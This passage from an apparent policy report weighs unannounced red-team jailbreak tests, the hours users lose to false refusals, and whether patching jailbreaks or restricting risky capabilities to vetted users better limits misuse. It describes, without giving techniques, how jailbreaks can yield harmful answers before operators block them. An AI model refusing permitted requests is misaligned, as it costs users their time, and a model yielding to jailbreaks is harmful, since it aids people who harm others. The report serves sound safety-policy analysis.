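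The unannounced tests take 2% of the budget and check the assumption that most affected the risk estimate, that staff block a jailbreak within a day. If red-teamers used a new jailbreak ten times and nobody noticed, the chance of noticing each use would be at most 26%, with 95% confidence, and there would be no evidence for the one-day assumption.

The budget leaves out most of the harm from false refusals because that harm falls on users. If each of the year's 3.65 million false refusals wastes one minute, users lose about 61,000 hours, which is 16 times the staff hours in the plan.

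### Continual repair or restricted access

People disagree about whether regular repair can keep a dangerous capability safe on a public service, or whether only vetted users should have it.

Repair works well when causing harm takes weeks of work and many answers. Every block forces the attacker to search again, and in the risk example this reduced the added successes from 0.83 a year to 0.018. Thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 found no universal cyber jailbreak, which suggests that defences can also improve under sustained attack. Restricting access takes useful tools away from many people who would never misuse them, including those who defend software against attack. It achieves little if other public models can do the same things, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 bypass. Vetting users also fails when an attacker steals or buys a trusted user's account.

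The first reason to limit access is that operators repair a defence only after a jailbreak has succeeded. If four answers were enough to cause severe harm, the novice in the example would have them on the sixth day, before the operator had blocked anything. Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Repair also depends on somebody noticing the attack, and similar jailbreaks may still work afterwards, as the UK institute expected with GPT-5.6.

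*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that if a key product in another industry failed key safety tests, its maker would recall it and delay the next version. The comparison is weaker for software, whose makers routinely repair security flaws while the product stays on sale. But a software flaw mostly endangers the product's own users, whereas a jailbroken model can help someone harm people who have never used it and can't protect themselves by installing an update.

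Each argument is sound for the cases it covers, so the operator should decide separately for each capability. Anthropic did something like this when it kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. Specialists can estimate how many answers an attacker would need, and the operator can compare that number with how many answers testers obtained in unannounced tests before staff blocked them. If an attacker needs fewer answers than the testers obtained, repair will come too late, and the operator should restrict access before anyone finds a jailbreak.
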